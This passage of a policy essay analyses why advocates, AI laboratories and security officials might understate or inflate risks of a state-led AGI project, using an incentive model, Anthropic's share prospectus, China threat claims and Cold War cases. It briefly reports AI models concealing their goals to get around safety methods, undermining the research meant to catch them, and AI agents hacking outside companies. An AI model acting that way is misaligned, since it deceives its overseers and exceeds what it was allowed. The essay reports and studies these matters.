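|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 100% (omission) | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the bottom row, the penalty after detection would be 100, as much as the approval is worth. The advocate still does best by leaving the figure out, because 19 times out of 20 there is no penalty.

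Detection in this sense can be rare even when the error is easy to find. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that someone finds the error, a 25 per cent chance that they then trace it to the advocate, and a 25 per cent chance that the advocate is still around to suffer the consequences. Then d = 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05. Errors about risk may be harder to find, since a real danger does not always lead to an accident.

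An advocate can value approval for reasons other than money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe promoters who manipulate forecasts because they believe their project will benefit society. Multiplying V by ten has the same effect in the model as dividing d by ten. An official who believes an AGI project would save the country from defeat could therefore have a stronger motive to understate the figures than a contractor who expects a fee. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject this justification because a false estimate can lead the state to fund a project that isn't worth its cost, or to pass over a better one.

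The model assumes that the advocate knows the true figure, that each step of understatement has the same effect on approval, and that the approver never learns to discount the advocate's figures. If approvers did discount them, as listeners do in Kartik's model, s would partly measure how much an honest advocate loses by refusing to understate. The model also treats silence as a claim of zero, although the penalty for omitting a number may be smaller than the penalty for giving a false one. Without measurements of V, s, d and K for an AGI project, the formula can show which changes would strengthen the incentive, but not whether any advocate has acted on it.

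### When it pays to overstate a risk

Some audiences fund a project because they fear a particular danger. Playing down that danger makes approval less likely, so s is negative. The best g is then also negative, meaning the advocate gains by overstating the danger. With s = −0.01, d = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the best choice is to overstate it by 10 per cent.

The sign of s can differ between dangers. A legislator might worry both that the project's own systems will escape control, which is a reason to vote against the project, and that China will build AGI first, which is a reason to vote for it. An advocate could therefore gain by understating the first danger and overstating the second.

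The same danger can also lead some legislators to oppose a project and others to support it. Suppose that understating the risk of loss of control by one step adds 1 percentage point to the chance of approval by reassuring cautious legislators. It also subtracts 2 points by losing the support of legislators who want AGI in government hands because it is dangerous. Then s = 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, and the advocate gains by overstating the danger. Aschenbrenner's argument that no start-up can be trusted with AGI would appeal to the second group. Knowing that an advocate wants approval is therefore not enough to predict whether they will understate or overstate the danger.

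### What weakens the incentive

People have more to lose by lying when they benefit from a reputation for accuracy. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who are under pressure to recommend the stocks of their bank's clients but can also earn more, now and later, if their recommendations prove accurate. The more their pay depends on accuracy, the less they exaggerate. An official who expects to ask Congress for money again next year has a similar reason to be careful, if Congress will know by then whether the first figure was right.

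Repeated dealings can also make the problem worse. A consultant who depends on a city for future work has a reason to please the city, even if the state government needs an accurate forecast. One manager told Flyvbjerg's researchers that most decent consultants will reject an obviously bad project, but that many have an incentive to keep doubtful ones going. Computer-game companies release titles often and have plenty of chances to learn, yet they keep announcing release dates they miss. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain this as an attempt to stop customers from buying a competitor's game in the meantime.

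Advocates gain less from approval if they would bear some of the resulting harm. If an advocate values approval at 100 but expects to suffer harm worth 40, V falls to 60. With d = 0.5, the best understatement then drops from 10 per cent to 6. Flyvbjerg and colleagues apply the same principle to money, recommending that, where possible, private financiers supply at least a third of a project's capital without a government guarantee. They also cite a British proposal for local authorities to pay at least 10 per cent of the cost of large transport schemes, or 25 per cent for light rail. A law that capped an AI company's liability for accidents would reduce its exposure and so strengthen its incentive to understate the risks.

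Losing control of an AGI system could harm the project's advocates along with everyone else, which should make them more cautious. How much more cautious depends on how much danger they think the project adds. An advocate will see little added danger if they believe a rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway, and almost none if they think the system is safe.

### Low figures without intent

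A sincerely optimistic advocate can give the same low figure as one who understates deliberately. In one experiment, psychology students took an average of 55 days to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted, though they had nothing obvious to gain from a low guess. In another study, a third of entrepreneurs were certain that they would succeed, although more than 80 per cent of such ventures fail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute most of these errors to delusion, because small entrepreneurs own most of their companies and would be deceiving themselves at their own expense.

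People can also be unaware of what has influenced an estimate. Researchers asked experienced estate agents to value a house, and varied the stated listing price by up to 11 per cent in either direction. The listing price affected the agents' valuations, but they insisted it had not, even after learning the results. Similarly, an official who starts from a promoter's low figure may add too little to it and sincerely believe the result is independent.

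Inexperience makes cost estimates less accurate. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied 44 pioneering chemical plants owned by companies such as 3M and Texaco, and found that construction cost more than twice the initial estimates. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, forecasts for ordinary process plants are more accurate, even though the same companies build them under similar incentives. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect the largest errors where people have both little chance to learn and a reason to deceive. An AGI project would meet both conditions, since nobody has built one before and its advocates would be competing for public money.

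In the model, doubling the penalty parameter K halves a deliberate understatement. A larger penalty might persuade a sincere optimist to check the evidence again, but would otherwise not change their estimate.

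## What do AI laboratories stand to gain, and do they play risk down or up?

AI laboratories could gain money, electricity and legal protection from a state-led project, but the leading ones might lose control of very valuable businesses. Their heads have warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so it isn't obvious that they have an incentive to play risk down.

### What laboratories have asked for

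In October 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. He suggested extending a 35 per cent tax credit for the chip industry to AI data centres, makers of AI servers and parts of the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). A company subtracts a tax credit from the tax it owes, so a $10 billion data centre that qualified in full would save its owner $3.5 billion.

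SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Lehane also proposed grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees. He wanted suppliers of copper, aluminium, electrical steel and rare earths to be eligible, and argued that direct funding could cut the wait for transformers and other grid equipment from years to months. OpenAI would benefit even if all of this money went to suppliers, because its data centres need power.

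Shortly after OpenAI sent the letter, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" in data-centre deals. Under a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the borrower pays less interest and taxpayers carry the risk of default. Friar soon walked the remark back, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, has said the company is not looking for a bailout.

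Senator Elizabeth Warren asked OpenAI when it would seek or accept government financial support, and wrote that she feared it was laying the groundwork for guarantees. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee contrasts Altman's denial with OpenAI's actions. Friar's retraction doesn't settle the matter, because she withdrew a remark about financing data centres, while Lehane had asked for guarantees for the data centres' suppliers.

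Tax credits and loan guarantees could also make a state-led project look cheaper than it is. A tax credit reduces the government's revenue, so it would not appear as spending in the project's budget. Under American budget rules, agencies must record an expected loss on the loans they guarantee, but that loss is an estimate. On $100 billion of guaranteed loans, a 10 per cent chance of default with half the money recovered gives an expected cost of $5 billion. An official who assumed a 5 per cent chance of default would record half that amount.

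Laboratories have asked for other kinds of help. In March 2025, when the White House invited ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and closer cooperation between laboratories and intelligence agencies to protect models from theft.

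Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, writes in a Townhall op-ed that the industry has since sought an exemption from antitrust law so that it can "operate safely". He calls the petition dubious. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a court might treat a pact to slow AI development as an agreement to limit supply.

### Which of these would come with a state-led project?

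The table compares what a project could give a laboratory with what the laboratory could get while staying independent.

| What a laboratory might want | With a state-led project | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Power, chips and grid equipment | Yes, especially if its orders had priority | Tax credits and loans would help |
| Secure income or financing | Yes, through multiyear contracts | Loan guarantees would help |
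| Protection from theft | Probably, with stricter rules for staff | Some, through work with intelligence agencies |
| Relief from state AI laws | Only if Congress included it | Yes, if Congress passed a separate law |
| Coordination with rivals | Yes, if the government did the coordinating | Possibly, with an antitrust exemption |
| Protection from lawsuits | Depends on the contract or the law | Yes, if legislators capped liability |

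Laboratories can get most of these benefits without a state-led project. A laboratory that mainly wants cheap power and financing can therefore argue that AI is vital to the nation without calling for such a project, in which it might lose its independence.

Protection from lawsuits may be the benefit that laboratories would find hardest to get elsewhere. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1), which a company must file before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A government could take over part of that risk, as Congress did for nuclear power, which would give laboratories a new reason to support a state-led project.

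Guaranteed government orders would also be valuable to a company with large bills it can't escape, because they would protect it if its sales stopped growing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's finding that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and that it can't cancel most of them. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion a year at the same pace.

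It doesn't look desperate for them, though. Its quarterly revenue had grown by 45 per cent in three months, and it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Mowshowitz considers it profitable on the measures that matter most. A company in that position has much less to gain from the state than one that can't pay its suppliers.

### What would laboratories lose?

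A laboratory's founders would stay in charge under a contract but not under outright state ownership, and Anthropic's founders have taken care to keep control. Under the structure Anthropic plans to adopt as a public company, Founder LLC will own one Class F share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern the company, will own a Class T share that lets the trust appoint a majority of the board. Neither share carries a claim on profits.

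This arrangement might make Anthropic cheap to take over, as Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* He imagines a company with 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each. The government could seize all of them for $200 million, or gain control by seizing 51 per cent for $102 million. At Anthropic, it might need only the two controlling shares. The US constitution requires "just compensation" for seized property, and a court might value two shares with no claim on profits at far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic is seeking.

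Porcaro considers a seizure unlikely in the near future, and admits that a court might be sceptical, shareholders would sue and engineers could leave. But his example shows why people at the same company might disagree about a state-led project. The founders could lose control and receive little for it, while outside shareholders would keep their claim on the profits. Some of those shareholders might welcome the government as a customer because it always pays.

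Laboratories would also lose some control over how people use their models. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

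Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic could survive a dispute with one customer by selling to others. A laboratory in a state-led project would find it harder to refuse the government. If the government classified the work, the laboratory might also be unable to publish its research or sell its best model.

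None of the requests described above endorses a state-led project. Lehane wanted the state to make private construction cheaper. Altman came closer in November 2025, when he suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure and keep the gains, but a government can own data centres without directing the development of AGI. Anthropic treats state control as a threat. According to Nolan, its prospectus lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. Porcaro thought that the filing might have left out the risk of seizure, so it may contain little about how a takeover could happen or what shareholders would receive.

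A laboratory that hasn't taken a position may still want one of these projects. It might prefer to wait for an offer, particularly if asking for public money would worry its investors.

### Is alarm a bid for protection?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower gains in AI capabilities. It followed a July incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies, and an open letter from over 1,300 laboratory employees. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Altman, Elon Musk, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within days.

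The historian Adam Tooze describes an immediate suspicion that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were spreading panic to bring in rules that would protect a fragile monopoly. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

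Rules can protect large companies because part of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of every size. A safety audit that costs $20 million would take 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over the past year, but all the revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million. A general slowdown can also preserve a lead. If one laboratory is six months ahead and every laboratory stops for a year, the leader will still be six months ahead when work starts again.

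Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups with paperwork. It is less persuasive about the largest companies, which might rather have a rule slow them all down than go through another year of expensive competition.

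Anthropic's terms for slowing down fit either a sincere or a self-interested motive. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has committed to independent evaluators on its own but wants the other terms to apply across the industry. A company might refuse to slow down alone because it sincerely fears the technology and thinks a less careful rival could overtake it, or only because it wants to protect its lead. Mowshowitz also describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without such self-improvement.

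The public warnings have so far produced a voluntary accord. President Trump invited the companies to the White House in September, and Thayer writes in Townhall that they helped shape the text, which he considers better than years of official rulemaking. The accord was better for the companies than a law written against their wishes. But the July incident had already made some response likely, so the accord is poor evidence that the companies issued the warnings in order to get it.

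Warning about AI risk can also hurt the companies that do it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic telling investors that its stance could bring heightened scrutiny or disproportionate regulation. Porcaro asks what would happen if the government finally believed what AI companies say about the danger, and one result might be nationalisation. By the logic of Kartik's model, these drawbacks give the warnings some credibility, though a company could still accept the drawbacks in return for a larger benefit.

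Tooze gives an older example of companies profiting from alarm. A Brookings Institution study estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of the money went to private contractors, who, he writes, did their best to keep Washington's foreign-policy establishment on alert so that the money would keep coming. The comparison with AI laboratories is imperfect because the contractors raised alarm about the enemy, while the laboratories also warn about their own product.

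### General alarm and a safer company

A laboratory can play risk both up and down by telling people that AI is very dangerous in general but that its own work is less dangerous than everyone else's. Governments choosing a partner would care about that difference.

Suppose officials will support a laboratory only if its AGI would be at least five percentage points less likely to cause a disaster than a rival's. If the true figures are 14 per cent for the laboratory and 15 per cent for the rival, the laboratory won't get their support. It could get it by claiming 10 per cent for itself and 20 per cent for the rival. Raising both true figures by ten points would sound much more alarming but would leave the difference at one point. An alarming speech therefore doesn't show that a company has been frank about its own systems.

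In their letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders say they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic presents the sale of shares as a step towards reducing the risks. Whether sincere or self-serving, this argument could lead an investor who accepts it to conclude that the more dangerous AI is, the more important it is to fund Anthropic.

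David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, sees a tension in how Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards AI that acts more independently, yet admits that safety may not keep up. He told CBS News that this was a question of governance with possible consequences for society (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The founders' argument resolves the tension only if Anthropic is safer than its rivals and doesn't make them go faster.

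In the autumn of 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions." Common Dreams reported that the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of this but noted that Wang had neither promised that Meta would slow down or stop nor called for the government to intervene.

Meta might answer by pointing to a pledge that Thayer says it has made, to devote most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards self-improvement. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in September that doing so is one of the surest ways to stay safe. Outsiders could check that pledge by measuring how Meta uses its computers, whereas a general warning gives them no commitment to check.

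### Comparing what companies tell different audiences

A fairer test of a laboratory's candour is to compare what it tells different audiences about the same danger at about the same time, in documents such as its submissions to government, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and its share prospectus. For each document, a researcher could record whether the company attributes the danger to its own models or to AI in general, how likely it thinks the danger is, and what it promises to do.

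If a company plays risk down to win public money, its warnings should be weakest in documents that ask for money. If it plays risk up to win protective rules, they should be strongest in documents about regulation. A candid company would give every audience the same account of the risks, allowing for each document's purpose. For instance, Lehane's request for a tax credit on transformers didn't need to discuss human extinction, so leaving it out wouldn't show that the company was playing risk down.

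The prospectus is useful because investors can sue if a company leaves out an important fact. They would struggle to sue over an unnecessary warning, so companies list almost every risk. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

Even so, Anthropic's list is unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. The section fills 93 of 335 pages, or 28 per cent, while the equivalent in SpaceX's filing took up at most about 15 per cent. Word counts can't show how candid a company has been, because one clear sentence about a serious danger could reveal more than thirty pages about tax and competition.

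In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that its models are now more able to get around some of its safety methods, for example by hiding their goals, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". The models also write much of the company's code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a model that misbehaved could undermine the work meant to catch it. A company trying to reassure people about its own products would have preferred to leave this out.

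The filing makes more cautious claims about extinction. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company. That describes what people worry about, and would be true even if the danger were tiny. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and concludes that Anthropic is playing the danger down "quite a lot".

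He may be slightly too harsh. Vesti.bg's *Спешен въпрос за 2 трилиона долара и края на света*, a Bulgarian news article, reports another passage in which Anthropic describes losing control of sufficiently powerful AI as a possible threat to global security of the highest order. Here Anthropic says how bad the outcome could be without attributing the thought to others, but the passage still gives investors no indication of how likely that outcome is.

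The table compares some of these passages with what Anthropic's people have said in public.

| Audience | Danger | Likelihood or timing | Whose systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, from Amodei | AI destroys humanity | 10 to 25 per cent | AI in general |
| The public, from a serving researcher | Human extinction | More than 10 per cent | AI in general |
| The public, from Amodei in September | A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | Possible within six to 12 months | AI in general |
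| Investors | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | No figure in the published quotations | Advanced AI |
| Investors | Models conceal their objectives | Already getting better at it | Anthropic's own |

Nolan reports Amodei's range, and the researcher's figure comes from Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, which appeared before the prospectus. Anthropic therefore gave potential investors a vaguer account of extinction risk than its chief executive had given the public. We would expect this from a company that softens its warnings for funders, but it could also be ordinary legal caution. Amodei's range is a personal judgement, and lawyers would be reluctant to let a company adopt a number that nobody can verify.

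Anthropic had a reason not to play down the risks too much in its filing. The State of AI pointed out beforehand that if the company underplayed the risk of extinction, one of its serving alignment leaders would be on the public record contradicting it. The same article predicted that lawyers would translate the danger into familiar business terms, and much of the filing reads that way. For example, Anthropic warns that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that the resulting incidents, regulation or reputational damage could hurt its business.

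Securities law is a weak check on the worst outcomes in any case. It protects people against losing money, and investors have little reason to compare companies by their chance of ending the world. Mowshowitz jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Nobody would be left to sue after such a disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit should do more to improve what companies disclose about accidents that people would survive.

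Even for those accidents, a prospectus covers only part of the harm, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If Anthropic were worth $1.4 trillion and one of its systems caused $5 trillion of damage, at least $3.6 trillion would fall on other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. The filing understates risk by defining it narrowly, but Anthropic didn't choose that definition, since the law requires companies to describe risks to investors.

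A general conclusion would require comparing more companies and more audiences. OpenAI filed for its IPO confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the public couldn't see its risk factors. Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House is too old to compare with a prospectus from October 2026, because the models changed so much in between. A new submission asking for a role in an AGI project would be more informative. Congress should read it carefully, because a company that left a danger out of it wouldn't face the lawsuits that investors can bring over a prospectus.

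## What do national-security officials stand to gain?

Officials who ran a state-led AGI project would gain a larger budget, authority over a new field and more control over information. They would also have a defence against blame if a rival got ahead. These gains give them reason to exaggerate how close China is to AGI, and little reason to discuss what could go wrong with the project.

### Budget, authority and secrecy

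If Belfield's "hundreds of billions" meant $200 billion, and the government spent it over five years, the department in charge would control $40 billion a year, compared with NASA's annual budget of about $25 billion. A programme of that size creates senior posts and gives its managers influence over other departments. Some officials may also hope to work later for the companies they fund.

Officials can gain authority without new spending. The 2024 recommendation would have had the secretary of defense give AI orders priority over others. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI. The founding memorandum lets the task force ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges in AI cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This could stop officials from interfering with each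 other's work, but it also gives more of them an interest in treating AI as a security matter.

An AGI project would need some secrecy, because a spy who copied the finished model would get most of what the government had paid for. But secrecy also means that fewer people can check a claim. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese AI models (November 2026), for example, has a classified annex. An official who says that the secret evidence is worse than the public evidence may be right, but outside experts can't check that claim.

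### Why the blame is lopsided

Losing a race is easy to see. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, amateurs around the world could pick up its radio signal. If China announced AGI first, Congress would immediately ask who had let it happen. The belief that the United States must not lose extends across both parties and into civil society, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), so an official who had argued for caution would have few defenders.

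A decision that raises the chance of a later accident is much harder to see. Usually no accident follows, and the official who took the risk appears to have judged it well. If an accident does happen, responsibility is as hard to assign as it is for a cost overrun, and nobody can prove that the accident wouldn't have happened anyway.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. An official chooses between a careful plan and a fast one, and expects to be blamed for 90 per cent of lost races but only 20 per cent of accidents. For simplicity, a lost race and an accident never happen together.

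| | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the race | 20% | 16% |
| Chance of a serious accident | 2% | 8% |
| Chance that one or the other happens | 22% | 24% |
| Chance of blame for losing | 18% | 14.4% |
| Chance of blame for an accident | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Total chance of blame | 18.4% | 16% |

The official would prefer the fast plan, without lying or wishing anyone harm, even though a public that considered the two outcomes equally bad would prefer the careful one.

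The same imbalance encourages threat inflation, presenting a rival's capability or intention as greater than the evidence supports. If China turns out not to have been racing, an official can say that China hid its work or that American efforts deterred it. An official who misses a real threat has no such excuse. Kuiken's advice to his fellow commissioners, to assume that China could surprise them at any time, would protect an official from blame for missing a threat. It is also reasonable advice if a surprise would do great harm.

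Threat inflation can also make the project's own dangers look small. Suppose that the first country to build AGI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, that later systems add no risk, and that an American project would certainly finish first. If China would otherwise have a 90 per cent chance of building AGI, the risk of disaster without the project is 9 per cent, so the project adds one percentage point. If China's chance is only 20 per cent, the project adds eight points. An official who exaggerates China's intention to build AGI can therefore make the project seem to add little risk without mentioning its safety.

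### Helberg's claim

When the commission released its 2024 report, one of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. None supported Helberg's claim.

The commissioners did describe China's long-standing wish to lead the world in AI. Lovely points out that a government can want this without trying to build AGI. China's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030, which he considers ordinary industrial growth.

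China may have been racing despite the missing evidence, and Lovely doesn't claim otherwise. A secret programme might leave little trace in public documents, and Helberg may have known things the commission couldn't publish. But Helberg stated the claim as a fact, when the commissioners could have labelled it an assumption, as they did in 2025 when they wrote that they were presuming a Chinese race in quantum computing.

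Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces and intelligence agencies and might gain from a large government AI programme. Reuters mentioned the role, so readers could take it into account, but the role doesn't show why he made the claim. It also doesn't explain the recommendation, which seems to have been Kuiken's idea. A financial disclosure could show whether a commissioner held shares in a likely contractor, but not what that commissioner believed about China.

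### What China appears to want

According to the best public evidence from 2026, the Chinese government has not made AGI its main goal, although its interest is growing. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, including in manufacturing, healthcare and education. He acknowledged that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about trying to achieve AGI. If Helberg meant those companies, his claim was more defensible, but most listeners would have taken "China" to mean the Chinese state.

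China's spending also suggests that it isn't racing at full speed. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan compares this with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. But American export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese companies back, so low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition. Chan does describe one Chinese effort as "Manhattan Project-like", but it aims to make the country largely self-sufficient in computer chips.

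In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths" for general AI. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but interprets "explore" as a sign of caution. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued".

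Even the translation is disputed. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant argued that the Chinese phrase translated as "AGI" means "general-purpose" AI and has appeared in government AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 document because it sets the country's top-level priorities. Both could be right, in which case an old and vague phrase now appears in a more important document.

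*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes to a similar view. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. *Two Loops* (2026), by researchers at the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also emphasises industry. It warns that China could build an advantage by collecting data from AI in its factories, even if export controls keep it from training the largest models. An American AGI project wouldn't do much to prevent that.

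None of these sources can rule out a secret programme, and evidence from 2026 can't settle what China was doing in 2024. But Helberg's claim went further than the public evidence, which makes it threat inflation even if he believed it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the race story is deliberate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction, and that many of its prominent promoters stand to benefit from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests instead that some people probably believe the story while others may be inflating the threat on purpose. The same paper warns that China may feel forced to race if the story takes hold, in which case Helberg's claim could come true partly because American officials had acted on it.

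### The missile gap

American officials badly overestimated the Soviet missile force after Sputnik. In 1957 and 1958, intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961 or 1962. An estimate in early 1960 was 140 to 200 by mid-1961. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union is now thought to have had four, while the United States had dozens.

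Estimates of Soviet missile numbers tended to match the interests of the armed service that made them. The Air Force, which ran the American long-range missile programme, argued for high numbers. Its intelligence chief still believed in September 1961 that the Soviets had about 50 launchers. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, preferred lower numbers. This pattern suggests that interests influenced the estimates, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. Honest analysts could have overestimated, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting about his missiles and they had photographs of only part of the country.

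Secrecy made the error harder to correct. President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, but some of his evidence came from secret U-2 spy flights. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won the presidency. Within his first year in office, better intelligence showed that the gap did not exist, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

Hastings-Woodhouse reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious. She wants any AGI project to put serious intelligence effort into measuring China's progress, for example by tracking how much electricity its data centres use. This could help officials assess China's AI capabilities, somewhat as satellites helped them assess missile arsenals. But a data centre that trains AGI may look much like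 one that runs shopping websites, so electricity use is better evidence of China's capabilities than of its intentions.

### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s, secrecy protected exaggerated claims about the X-ray laser, part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. A nuclear bomb would explode in space, and rods around it would turn some of the energy into X-ray beams just before the blast destroyed the rods.

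Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped found the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote to Reagan's science adviser in December 1983 that the laser was entering its engineering phase, which implied that the basic physics was largely settled. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programme, drafted a correction, but the director, Roger Batzel, didn't let him send it. A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser, that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles flew into its field of view. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel stopped that one too. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985.

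The people who received Teller's letters had security clearances, but they relied on the laboratory to explain the results. Most outside physicists couldn't see the test data. The dispute became public in late 1987, and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported on the accuracy of the claims in June 1988, four and a half years after the first letter. The United States never deployed an X-ray laser. Teller may well have believed what he wrote, since he was famous for his enthusiasm, but that didn't help the officials deciding what to fund.

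Satellites corrected the missile estimates from outside the Air Force, but the people best able to correct Teller worked for the laboratory developing the laser. An AGI project would have the same problem with its safety tests if everyone who could see the results depended on the project for a job.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, so he is responsible both for estimating China's progress and for leading the effort to stay ahead of it.

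The Force is not a state-led AGI project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out that it isn't a research laboratory, and press accounts of its announcement and charter mention no budget. The Italian newspaper Il Giornale compares it to the Manhattan Project because it concentrates decisions in the executive and leaves Congress out, at least for now. That is a fair description of who holds the power, but the Force's first job is to produce a report, not to build something as the Manhattan Project built the bomb.

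The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter allows the administration to extend the work or transfer it to a government agency. The temporary task force could therefore become a permanent office.

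Two of Clayton's three vice chairs came from the technology business. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was once chief business officer at Uber. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton used to chair the board of Apollo Global Management, an investment company. These past jobs might make the men more sympathetic to AI companies, or better at noticing when a company is bluffing.

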